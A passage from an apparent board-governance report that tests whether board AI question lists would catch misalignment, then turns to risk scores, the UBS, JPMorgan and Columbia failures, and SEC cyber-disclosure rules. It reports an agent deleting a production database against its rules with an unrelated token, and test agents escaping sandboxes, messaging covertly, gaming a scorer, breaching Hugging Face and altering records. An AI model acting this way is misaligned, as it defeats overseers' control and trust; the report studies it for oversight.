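| Solway and Flynn, checklist | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Incidents and near misses; rules for human oversight and approval |
| Gartner | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 | Safeguards against errors, including how often people override the AI |
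| McKinsey panel | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Where humans are involved |
| Lowenstein Sandler | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Authority; permissions; logs; reconstructing events |
| Total | 77 | 1 | 13 | 63 | |

The 63 misses are not a fault in themselves. Boards also have to ask about cost, copyright and staffing, and one good question about misalignment may be enough. Every list has at least one item that could reveal it. The coding is also strict, since a question counts as a miss if a manager could answer it truthfully without mentioning misalignment. One of Touhill's questions is what risks the company takes on by using AI. It counts as a miss, even though a well-informed manager might reply with an excellent account of misalignment. The table therefore shows which questions guarantee an answer about misalignment, though a good conversation may cover it anyway.

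Solway and Flynn's seven-point checklist leaves out the one item on their longer list that names misalignment. In that item, the 22nd, they warn that AI "may optimize for metrics that conflict with organizational values". Their example is Facebook's news feed, which promoted divisive posts because these drew more reactions. In the checklist, they do tell boards to expect a regular dashboard that includes incidents and near misses, which would reveal misalignment if staff recorded it there.

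The McKinsey panel shows a similar loss. Its moderator, Rich Isenberg, compared an AI agent to a two-year-old who walks down the hallway as instructed but draws on the walls. He also said that an agent approving invoices needs more controls than one managing a calendar. Talreja's four questions were about how the company is changing, the effects on cost and growth, and where humans are involved. Only the last is likely to lead a director to Isenberg's point, and a manager could take even that as a question about staffing.

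Gartner's list uses "alignment" to mean whether AI projects fit the company's strategy and costs. Another question covers departures from ethical principles by the organisation rather than by its AI systems, so a manager could answer it by describing a staff hotline.

Touhill's list concentrates on security, as expected in a cyber-risk handbook. Four of its questions concern attackers who use AI or target the company's own AI systems. One of these also covers how the company monitors its AI, but in relation to outside attacks, so it counts as a miss. Another question concerns insurance for an AI system that "acts in a manner" that harms outsiders. Whoever wrote it was clearly thinking of something like misalignment, but the company can answer in full by describing its insurance policy, so this is also a miss. A more generous coder might count both questions, which would bring Touhill's total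 to 3 of 23.

Even a good question does not help a board if nobody in the company knows the answer. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, report that only 21% of boards in an NACD survey of 211 had audited where their companies used AI. A company that does not know where its agents run cannot say what they can access. Sandlin and colleagues also warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight. This can happen without dishonesty, because a manager asked a broad question will tend to answer the part that the company already measures.

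### An access question at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account of what happened there on 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live customer database, and the backups were in the same place.

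The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to the provider's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

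Two things had to go wrong for the deletion to happen. The agent broke written rules against destructive actions that nobody had requested. It also found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane blames Railway for not offering tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replies that they existed but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since made all such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

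This may or may not have been misalignment. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, which sounds like an ordinary error. It also wrote that it had decided on the deletion by itself when it should have asked first, which fits the definition of misalignment. Neither statement is strong evidence, because models write such explanations after the event and they may not describe what caused the action. The OECD entry, which is partly AI-generated, contains both readings, describing the agent as having misinterpreted its task and attributing the harm to its "autonomous decision".

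Suppose Crane had worked through the lists in late March. He could truthfully have answered Gartner's question about safeguards against AI errors by citing the project's safety rules and Cursor's own protections, and felt reassured. Touhill's question about access would have helped him more. Its first part is whether agents can reach only the data they are authorised to use, and its second is how the company tests this. Crane would probably have answered yes to the first part in good faith. The second would have exposed the problem if it had led someone to look for every credential the agent could reach and check what each could do.

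Asking one of the questions that don't cover misalignment might have prevented much of the damage. Touhill suggests asking what the company's "plan B" is if an AI system fails, and how it tests that plan. A practice run at restoring the database would have shown that the newest separate backup was months old. The test would not have made the agent more likely to follow its rules, but PocketOS could have recovered faster after the agent broke them.

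### A near-miss question at OpenAI

Access was harder to judge at OpenAI, where staff had built and tested barriers around their agents. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. The agents got around these limits, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

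Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the events of 7 to 13 July for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it because it might help the group.

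OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents also misjudged the scorer. They already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing on the test.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, which decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. They could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read transcripts too long for people to get through. But they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, so their main finding, that many agents knowingly went beyond their task, does not depend on a few odd cases.

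Before the August reports, a board could easily have treated the event as a cybersecurity problem. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement, on 21 July, and mentioned alignment only when describing what the company would improve. Its August account identifies four patterns of misalignment: gaming the test, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A slide based on the July statement would have led directors to ask about software flaws and patches, but given them little reason to ask why the models were cheating.

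The agents gained their first deep access to Hugging Face on 11 July, so the test date is 11 June. The answer to Touhill's access question would probably have falsely reassured the board. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and a manager could have said so in good faith, but an agent had already reached the internet on 26 May.

Solway and Flynn's checklist item on incidents and near misses would have come closer. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. This was a near miss, and a fully informed answer on 11 June would have included it. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled the response did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed. Fortune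 (2026) reports that even during the attack, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. An executive might therefore have sincerely told the board in June that there had been no near misses.

Asking which AI systems run without the company's usual monitoring would also have worked, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. Someone at OpenAI could have looked that up in June. None of the five lists without a link to the break-in includes this question. The nearest equivalent is a metric in Gartner's list, the percentage of AI systems for which the company tracks incidents. That metric would have helped only if OpenAI had counted test runs as systems, and most board lists cover the AI a company puts to work, not models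 it is still testing.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

### Allowing for hindsight

Both tests have that weakness. Once the cause is known, the right question looks obvious, and a determined checker can read it into almost any list. For example, OpenAI's report on what went wrong prompted the "usual monitoring" question above.

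One safeguard is to ask whether people had enough information at the time to think of the question. In the PocketOS case, they did. Solway and Flynn describe a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, deleted a database after its user told it to make no changes. Crane cites a Cursor agent that ran commands in December 2025 after its user told it not to run anything. A director who had read about either case could reasonably have asked in March what the company's own agent could delete.

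The Hugging Face event was less predictable. Researchers have known for a decade that AI systems game their tests, and OpenAI's account includes an old example, a boat-racing program that circled to collect points without finishing the course. But few directors in June would have thought to ask whether hundreds of agents were leaving each other messages. It is fairer to judge a list by its general questions, such as those about near misses and monitoring, which a board would have had reason to ask anyway.

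It also helps to check a list against events that happened after it came out. Touhill's list dates from 16 April and Solway and Flynn's from 29 April, so the Hugging Face break-in could not have influenced either. PocketOS is a weaker test of Solway and Flynn's list, which came out five days after that incident.

Neither test can show how often a question raises a false alarm. Many companies probably have overly powerful credentials that their agents never misuse, and nobody publishes reports about those. A list that would have caught only the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents may also simply fit those two cases. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists other incidents that could be used to check it, all of which came to light between late July and early August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cases,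 one of which went unnoticed for months. Meta reported that one of its models had breached an outside company during a security test. Researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers.

### The dispute over "rogue"

News reports often described both events as AI "going rogue". Critics of the phrase think it excuses the companies involved. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Reuters event in September that he would resist talk of agents with "wills and desires of their own". *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as adding that, in many cases where companies claimed to have lost control, the records would show that the agents had done what they were told. In remarks reproduced by Governance Intelligence, the social scientist Hannes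 Cools similarly argued that, in the Hugging Face case, people chose to switch off specific safeguards and the AI followed its instructions.

Much of this is right. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards because it wanted to see the most its models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests by a factor of more than 100. People chose to run the tests without them, and a board could have asked about that choice.

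The claim that the agents did as they were told fits neither event well. OpenAI asked its agents to attack specific test software, and their reasoning shows they knew Hugging Face was not that software. Some refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents had the same kind of access but used it differently, so access alone cannot explain the attack. At PocketOS, the agent had a written rule against what it did.

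In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) sides with Ferguson but accepts that PocketOS complicates the argument. The agent there broke its instructions, but its token gave it the access to do so. Brinsa concludes that companies should be able to show who gave an agent its instructions and permissions. That would establish who was responsible for the access, but not why the agent ignored the rule.

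Others worry that treating such events purely as access failures will leave that second question unanswered. Fortune (2026) reported that soon after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives demanded more detail, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. The answers affect the remedy, because if training rewarded cheating, a company could tighten every permission and still have a model that looks for ways around them. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task had become more common during one of the training runs behind its main model, and that training had reinforced them.

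"Rogue" can also make an event sound smaller than it was. The Chartered Governance Institute's *New report on AI hack raise serious governance questions* notes that early accounts described a single overzealous agent, and that METR's investigation later found hundreds working together. A board that pictured one faulty agent might have been satisfied to hear that the company had shut it down.

The dispute has legal consequences too. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. He also describes testimony from the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators but doubts that hacking laws easily cover what agents do. The main US statute applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. Calling the agent a tool does not establish that intent if nobody at the company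 meant to break in.

Someone checking a list can look for both kinds of question. The first kind covers what people allowed: the permissions they gave, the safeguards they switched off and who approved these decisions. The second covers what the system did with that freedom, especially when it went against instructions. Most of the items coded as indirect in the table belong to the first kind. Solway and Flynn's near-miss item is the clearest example of the second.

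### Whether guidance changed after July

Board advisers responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (2026) gave clients of the law firm Allens five steps to take and questions to ask. On 13 August, Schindlinger (2026), who runs the Diligent Institute, told directors that the problem was a system pursuing a goal in a way its testers had not expected, rather than malicious intent. Her description is close to a definition of misalignment, though she did not use the word.

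The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) went further and launched a new edition of its guide to AI governance. Shaw (2026), in *Governing AI in the agentic era*, reports that more than 2,000 directors joined the launch webinar and that the guide was updated partly because of the move from chatbots to autonomous agents. Her article appeared on 10 August, only 20 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the guide, which was produced with a university institute, was probably almost finished when OpenAI made the disclosure.

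Advisers had been turning their attention to AI agents for months before the events of July, which may have sped up the change. AICD's *Decoding agentic AI for time-poor directors* (2025) warned that boards could cede control to systems they did not fully understand, and recommended audits and stress tests. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 1 April 2026) gave Australian boards a guide and checklist. KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI*, also published before the break-in, describes agents as starting to act on a company's behalf. EY had already advised boards to ask management for five controls within 90 days, the first of which was clear permission levels for agents.

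The questions have shifted mainly towards permissions and records. Four of Lowenstein Sandler's five questions would reveal misalignment indirectly, a much higher share than in any other list. But they are questions for investigators after something has gone wrong, and none covers why the system acted as it did.

They also depend on accurate logs, as does Ferguson's argument about what the records will show. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record differ from what they had done. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, and the transcripts still contained the steps that set them up. Even so, a director who asks what logs exist should also ask whether the agent can alter them.

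To find out whether boards are now getting better questions, someone would have to code successive editions of the same list by the same rule. The NACD's list is a good candidate, because its April edition predates both events and contains only one item that would reveal misalignment. Until a new edition appears, boards can follow the advice of Guy Gecht, who chairs the computer accessories maker Logitech and spoke on the McKinsey panel. After another company's faulty software update caused a global IT outage in 2024, he asked the two public companies whose boards he sits on how they could avoid the same thing. If a board asked this about Hugging Face, managers who had read the July statement would review sandboxes and software flaws, while those who had read the August reports would look for agents that cheat.

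## Choosing a score or chart that does not hide rare, severe failures

A director can ask the right question and get back only a number or a colour. Boards often prefer such answers because they can compare dozens of risks on one page. The usual scores and charts work reasonably well for frequent, moderate losses but badly for rare, severe ones, as simple arithmetic shows.

### What value at risk leaves out

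Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, which is a cut-off in a set of outcomes ordered by size. A company's 95% VaR for a year is the smallest amount that its loss that year has no more than a 5% chance of exceeding. In symbols, if L is the year's loss, the 95% VaR is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 5%.

This definition depends on how likely a loss is to exceed the cut-off, but not on how far it might exceed it. Suppose one company has a 4% chance each year of losing £1 million, another has a 4% chance of losing £1 billion, and otherwise neither loses anything. Both have a 95% VaR of zero, because each company's chance of losing more than zero is below 5%. Their 97% VaRs would be £1 million and £1 billion. A director who sees only the 95% VaR may not know that choosing 97% instead would have made the billion-pound risk visible.

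Adding up the VaRs of a company's divisions can also understate the company's risk. Suppose two divisions each have a 4% chance of losing £1 billion, and the two risks are independent. Each division correctly reports a 95% VaR of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 5%, and a finance chief who adds the two figures also gets zero. But the chance that neither division loses money is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance of at least one loss. That is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR for the whole company is £1 billion.

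*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. One is subadditivity: the combined risk of two holdings should never be greater than the sum of their separate risks. Measures based on quantiles, including VaR, can fail this test. A company that relies on VaR can therefore remove a risk from its reports by dividing a business into parts, much as the manufacturer's agent gets a large bill past review by splitting it. VaR passes the test if losses follow a bell curve, as daily movements in share prices very roughly do, but it can fail when losses are rare and large, like those in the example.

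GlobalCapital's *VaR VS. EXPECTED TAIL LOSS* compares VaR with a measure that avoids this fault, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 5% of years, the company with the smaller risk loses £1 million four times out of five, so its expected tail loss is £800,000, compared with £800 million for the company with the larger risk. The two divisions together have an expected tail loss of £1.032 billion, less than the £1.6 billion total they would report separately. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has since replaced VaR with this kind of average in its rules on trading risk. But the analyst still has to estimate a probability. If a failure has never happened and the analyst enters its likelihood as zero, its expected tail loss is also zero.

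### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Most companies outside banking are more likely to use a risk matrix. This one has three bands for likelihood and three for severity.

| Chance in a year | Loss under £1 million | £1 million to £100 million | Over £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Amber |

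On this grid, a 51% chance of losing £1.1 million is red, a 45% chance of losing £90 million is amber, and a 9% chance of losing £90 million is green. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the amount, is £561,000 for the red risk, £40.5 million for the amber one (about 72 times as much) and £8.1 million for the green one (more than 14 times as much). A board that worked through its red risks first would therefore start with the smallest expected loss of the three.

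The problem arises because the bands are so wide that losses of £1.1 million and £90 million count as equally severe. Moving the boundaries would fix the problem for this pair of risks but create it for others.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most of the other pairs share a colour or fall in cells whose ranges overlap. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes one of his examples, based on a US military safety standard, in which a matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

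The errors are worst when the likelier risks are the milder ones. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's results, points out that this pattern is common and that a random ranking can then beat the matrix. Cox illustrates this with a four-cell grid on which likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk is green if both are low and amber if one of them is high. Suppose the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every risk on the list. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is amber, and the product is 0.065. A risk with a likelihood of 0.37 and a severity of 0.38 is green, and the product is 0.14. Every amber risk on this list has a smaller product than every green one, so the matrix ranks all of these pairs wrongly, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

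Another of Cox's results concerns rare disasters. The designer of a matrix presumably wants every red risk to be worse than every green one. If so, no cell in the lowest band of likelihood can be red, however severe the loss, because the band goes down to zero and each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss. Cox showed that if the designer also wants the colours to change gradually and consistently across a three-colour grid, the whole band must be green. The grid above has an amber cell in its bottom right-hand corner, so it rates rare disasters higher than his conditions allow.

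Some companies rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5). The ratings are only ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Raising severity from 4 to 5 might represent an increase in losses from £10 million to £1 billion, but it raises the score by only a quarter.

### Where a risk with no loss history would land

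The manufacturer's agent handles about 10,000 disputed invoices a year. So far it has split a few of them, but the same failure could be worse. To raise its clearance figures as quickly as possible, the agent might start paying every disputed bill in full, in instalments small enough to escape review. If the average bill is $15,000, this could cost up to $150 million in a year, which would fall in the top severity band on a grid with the same bands in dollars.

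A risk manager who estimates likelihood by counting past severe losses will find none and choose the lowest band, so the risk will be rated amber at most. If the manager also judges severity by the largest loss so far, perhaps a few thousand dollars, the rating will be green. A value-at-risk (VaR) model built on the same records gives zero.

But a short clean record is weak evidence. The agent may have run for two years without this failure, but if the true chance were 50% a year, there would be a one in four chance of seeing no failures in that time. The standard 95% upper limit after two clean years is about 78% a year. The records therefore fit all three bands of likelihood, and the risk could be amber or red. It would take 29 clean years to bring the upper limit below 10%, even if the chance stayed the same, and few companies will run the same model for that long.

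An engineer would probably reject 78% as absurd, and with good reason. The company's bank may block unusual payments, or suppliers may return money they were not expecting. A board could check these safeguards if it knew the estimate depended on them. But a square on a grid doesn't show whether the estimate came from such safeguards or from an empty column in a spreadsheet.

All of this applies to any new risk. The invoice agent's splits look like normal payments, so a count of zero may also mean only that nobody has checked for them.

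### UBS and the holdings that added nothing to VaR

The Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by American home loans to borrowers with poor credit. The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many such securities and divide the income into layers. UBS held about $50 billion of the safest layers, known as "super senior", which had the top credit rating, AAA, and would take losses only after all the other layers had failed.

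Because of that rating, staff treated the holdings as adding nothing to VaR. As a result, key internal risk reports omitted them, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). Senior managers also received only net figures, which left out any holding the bank had hedged (insured against loss). For many of the super senior holdings, this insurance covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS's own report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, says the trading desk regarded such a position "as fully hedged". On a $1 billion holding, 4% protection pays for the first $40 million of losses. If the holding lost a fifth of its value, the bank would lose another $160 million, even though the net figure beforehand would have been zero.

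By August 2007, UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs in positions that would lose money if the US mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion in positions that would gain. Nobody gave the bank's senior managers a short overview of its total exposure.

The bank also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises. These could have revealed what VaR missed, but according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, both the tests and the VaR model relied on data from five years of fairly steady growth. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that staff had considered harsher assumptions but rejected them as unrealistic.

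Other problems besides VaR contributed to UBS's losses. The board had set ambitious growth targets for the investment bank, which could borrow cheaply because of the whole group's credit rating and had no hard limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007. Internal auditors had told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could lose value suddenly, and the investigators found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee did order a wider study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The commission accepted that almost every other bank had made the same errors and that supervisors had also missed the danger.

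The investigators found no evidence that anyone had deliberately concealed the risk. Managers believed the reports and were still adding to the holdings in the second quarter of 2007. The commission thought a limit on the face value of the holdings would have compensated for what the VaR reports missed. Face value is a much cruder measure than VaR, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion of how safe the securities are.

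*5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that UBS later took its US mortgage holdings out of its daily VaR calculation, because VaR was not an adequate measure for assets so hard to sell. Its VaR fell from 665 million francs to 306 million. UBS explained the change, but a director who followed only the headline figure would have thought the bank had halved its risk.

### JPMorgan and the new model

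JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its London traders had built a position too large to sell easily.

In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new VaR model, which cut the office's VaR by about half. This put the traders back well within the limit, and they kept adding to the position. JPMorgan first told investors that the office's VaR averaged $67 million in the first quarter. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank went back to the old model in May and corrected the figure to $129 million.

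Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that, according to the bank's own inquiry, part of the drop in VaR came from an error in a spreadsheet formula. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct result would be 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Market prices therefore seemed about half as volatile as they were.

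A summary with both models' VaR figures for a few months would have shown that the reported risk fell on the day the model changed, while the position kept growing. A director could not have seen this from the reported VaR alone.

The inquiry also blamed weak oversight. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the office's risk committee seldom met, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. Its chief risk officer was new and still learning the job while the traders built the position.

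People who looked only at VaR missed the risk, but other measures showed it. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the office had broken its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Early that year, a measure of extreme losses that regulators required had put the possible yearly loss at $6.3 billion, very close to what the bank went on to lose. One of the office's risk officers dismissed the results as "garbage".

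### Columbia and the last line of a slide

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Boeing engineers assessed the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their results to NASA on slides.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reproduces the most important slide. According to the slide's title, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the engineers' method had predicted more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than tests had found. This reassurance rested on tests with 3-cubic-inch pieces of foam, but the engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The slide gave these sizes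 in its last line, in the smallest type.

Unlike the UBS reports, this slide contained the crucial fact, but the board's investigators thought a senior manager could easily read it without realising that it concerned a danger to life. The managers in charge of the flight then heard an even shorter spoken summary of the engineers' work. The investigators used Tufte's analysis of the slide, and Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, took the investigators' comments as a sign that they were frustrated with NASA's slides.

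A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, senior managers let it be known in the days after launch that the foam strike was not a safety issue, before any analysis had started. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit and never got them. The slide was also about the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. The board found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. It concluded, in another passage on Spaceflight Now, that the shuttle programme's management was as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

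The slide probably made it easier for managers to keep a belief they already held.

### The case for scores

These three cases may give too bleak a picture, because inquiries study disasters. People rarely publish long reports about a bank whose VaR limit stopped a trader in time, or a factory that replaced a valve because it was red on a chart.

Scores also make people compare risks they would otherwise discuss separately. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused and makes its priorities somewhat more consistent, and that the discussion it prompts can be more useful than the rating. Someone who has to place fraud, fire and misalignment on the same grid must at least explain why one is higher than another. But Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings.

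Talbot points out that many readers take Cox's article as a condemnation of risk matrices, although it concludes only that people should use them "with caution" and explain the judgments behind them. Talbot also criticises the article's example for defining severity poorly and likelihood hardly at all. Better definitions would make two people more likely to choose the same cell, but they would not make the cells narrower. A fairer reply to Cox is that companies do not compare randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Some real lists will be easier to rank than his figure implies, but a list that mixes common nuisances with rare disasters will be harder.

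Words, the obvious substitute for numbers, are vaguer. In 1951, US intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on that wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ratings such as "low" in AI developers' reports may likewise mean different things to the people who agree on them.

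Another advantage of a number over a rating such as "moderate" is that people can check it against actual losses. UBS reported that its losses exceeded its VaR on 11 days in the first quarter of 2008. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% VaR on fewer than one day per quarter on average, so anyone could see that the model was failing.

A more detailed summary can still hide rare, severe failures. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS's systems had produced a lot of information but not the few facts that would have given early warning.

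### What to put beside the score

A writer who has to use a matrix can draw a risk as a bar covering every cell that the evidence allows. For the manufacturer, the bar for the risk that the agent pays every disputed bill would stretch from amber to red, and a director would see at once that nobody knows the likelihood. Making each band ten times as wide as the last, with separate bands for chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, also helps keep rare risks from all falling in one row. Managers can widen ranges to avoid ever being wrong, so a good range comes with the evidence behind it, such as "4 cases in 200 tests".

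A company can report a worst-case loss without estimating any probabilities. It writes a fixed list of bad events, works out its loss in each one and reports the largest. Artzner and colleagues showed that methods based on scenarios can meet all four of their conditions, including the one that VaR fails, which is that the figure for two divisions together must not exceed the sum of their separate figures. The worst-case method meets this condition because, in any event on the list, each division loses no more than it would in its own worst event.

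The result depends on which scenarios are on the list, as UBS's stress tests showed. If the people who run a business choose its scenarios, they may leave out the ones that seem far-fetched. One remedy is to start with a loss that would ruin the company and ask what could cause it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, argues that people who debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would do better to map out possible accidents and check that the critical controls work. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice suits risks without a loss history, because staff can test a control even if they can't estimate how often they will need it.

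Some risks should have their own line, marked "not estimated", so that a writer doesn't enter "low" only because the form requires something. Difficult subjects can then sit on that line for years, and anyone can add their personal worries to it. The company can limit both problems by admitting only risks with a specific mechanism and a worst case above a set amount, and by naming a person who must report by a set date on what an estimate would require.

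The manufacturer's summary might then look like this, with invented figures for misread invoices.

| Risk from the invoice agent | How often in a year | Worst plausible cost in a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads invoices | 300 to 400 times | $1 million | Two years of corrected payments |
| It splits disputed bills to avoid review | 50 to 500 times, if it behaves as it did in tests | $7.5 million paid without review | 4 cases in 200 tests; live records do not show splits |
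| It pays every disputed bill in full | Not estimated | $150 million | No known cases, but only two years of use and few manual checks |

On the matrix, the first of these risks would be amber because it is certain to happen but does little harm. The last would be amber or green. In the table, the two are easy to tell apart.

Readers of the table can also ask how much money the agent can pay out before a person checks. They don't need to estimate a probability to answer this. At present, the manufacturer limits each payment but not the total. The Swiss investigators found the same gap at UBS, where most business lines had no limit on their holdings. If the manufacturer capped the agent's payments on disputed bills at $200,000 a day and had someone check them every Monday, the agent could pay out at most $1.4 million between checks.

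## Deciding what must be reported upwards: lessons from cybersecurity disclosure rules

A risk table can include only what staff pass on to whoever writes it. In many companies, the person who notices a problem decides whether to mention it. Since 2023, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required US public companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within days and to describe once a year how they manage cybersecurity risk. The reports go to investors, but a company can't produce them unless the staff who find an intrusion tell the executives who decide what to disclose.

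### From guidance to a rule

The SEC began with advice. In 2011, its staff pointed out that no disclosure requirement mentioned cybersecurity, but that existing requirements, such as those on risk factors and legal proceedings, could still oblige a company to disclose an attack. In 2018, the commissioners issued their own guidance, which also covered internal procedures and insider trading by people who know about an attack before investors do.

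The 2011 guidance led to more disclosure, but each disclosure became less informative. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) reviews research on this period. Before the guidance, few companies mentioned cyber risk in their annual reports, and those that did were more likely to suffer a breach later. Afterwards, far more companies mentioned it, and the link with later breaches weakened. The same could happen with misalignment. A company that acknowledges it today has probably looked into it, but we won't be able to assume that if lawyers start adding the word to every annual report.

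The SEC proposed a binding rule in March 2022. According to SEC (2023), companies disclosed very different amounts of detail, some mixed cyber risks with unrelated ones, and there was evidence that some incidents went unreported. The SEC received more than 150 comment letters on the proposal. Investor groups wanted information they could compare across companies, while business groups warned that details would help attackers and that small companies would struggle with the cost. Some, including the Bank Policy Institute, also argued that companies would design their security around the rule's headings instead of their own needs. Short lists of AI risks raise the same worry, because managers may focus on whatever they have to describe.

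### The two parts of the rule

The SEC adopted the rule in July 2023. Its first part is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which US companies announce important events. A company must file within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material under the usual securities-law test. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact. If some of these facts are still missing, the company must add them later in an amendment.

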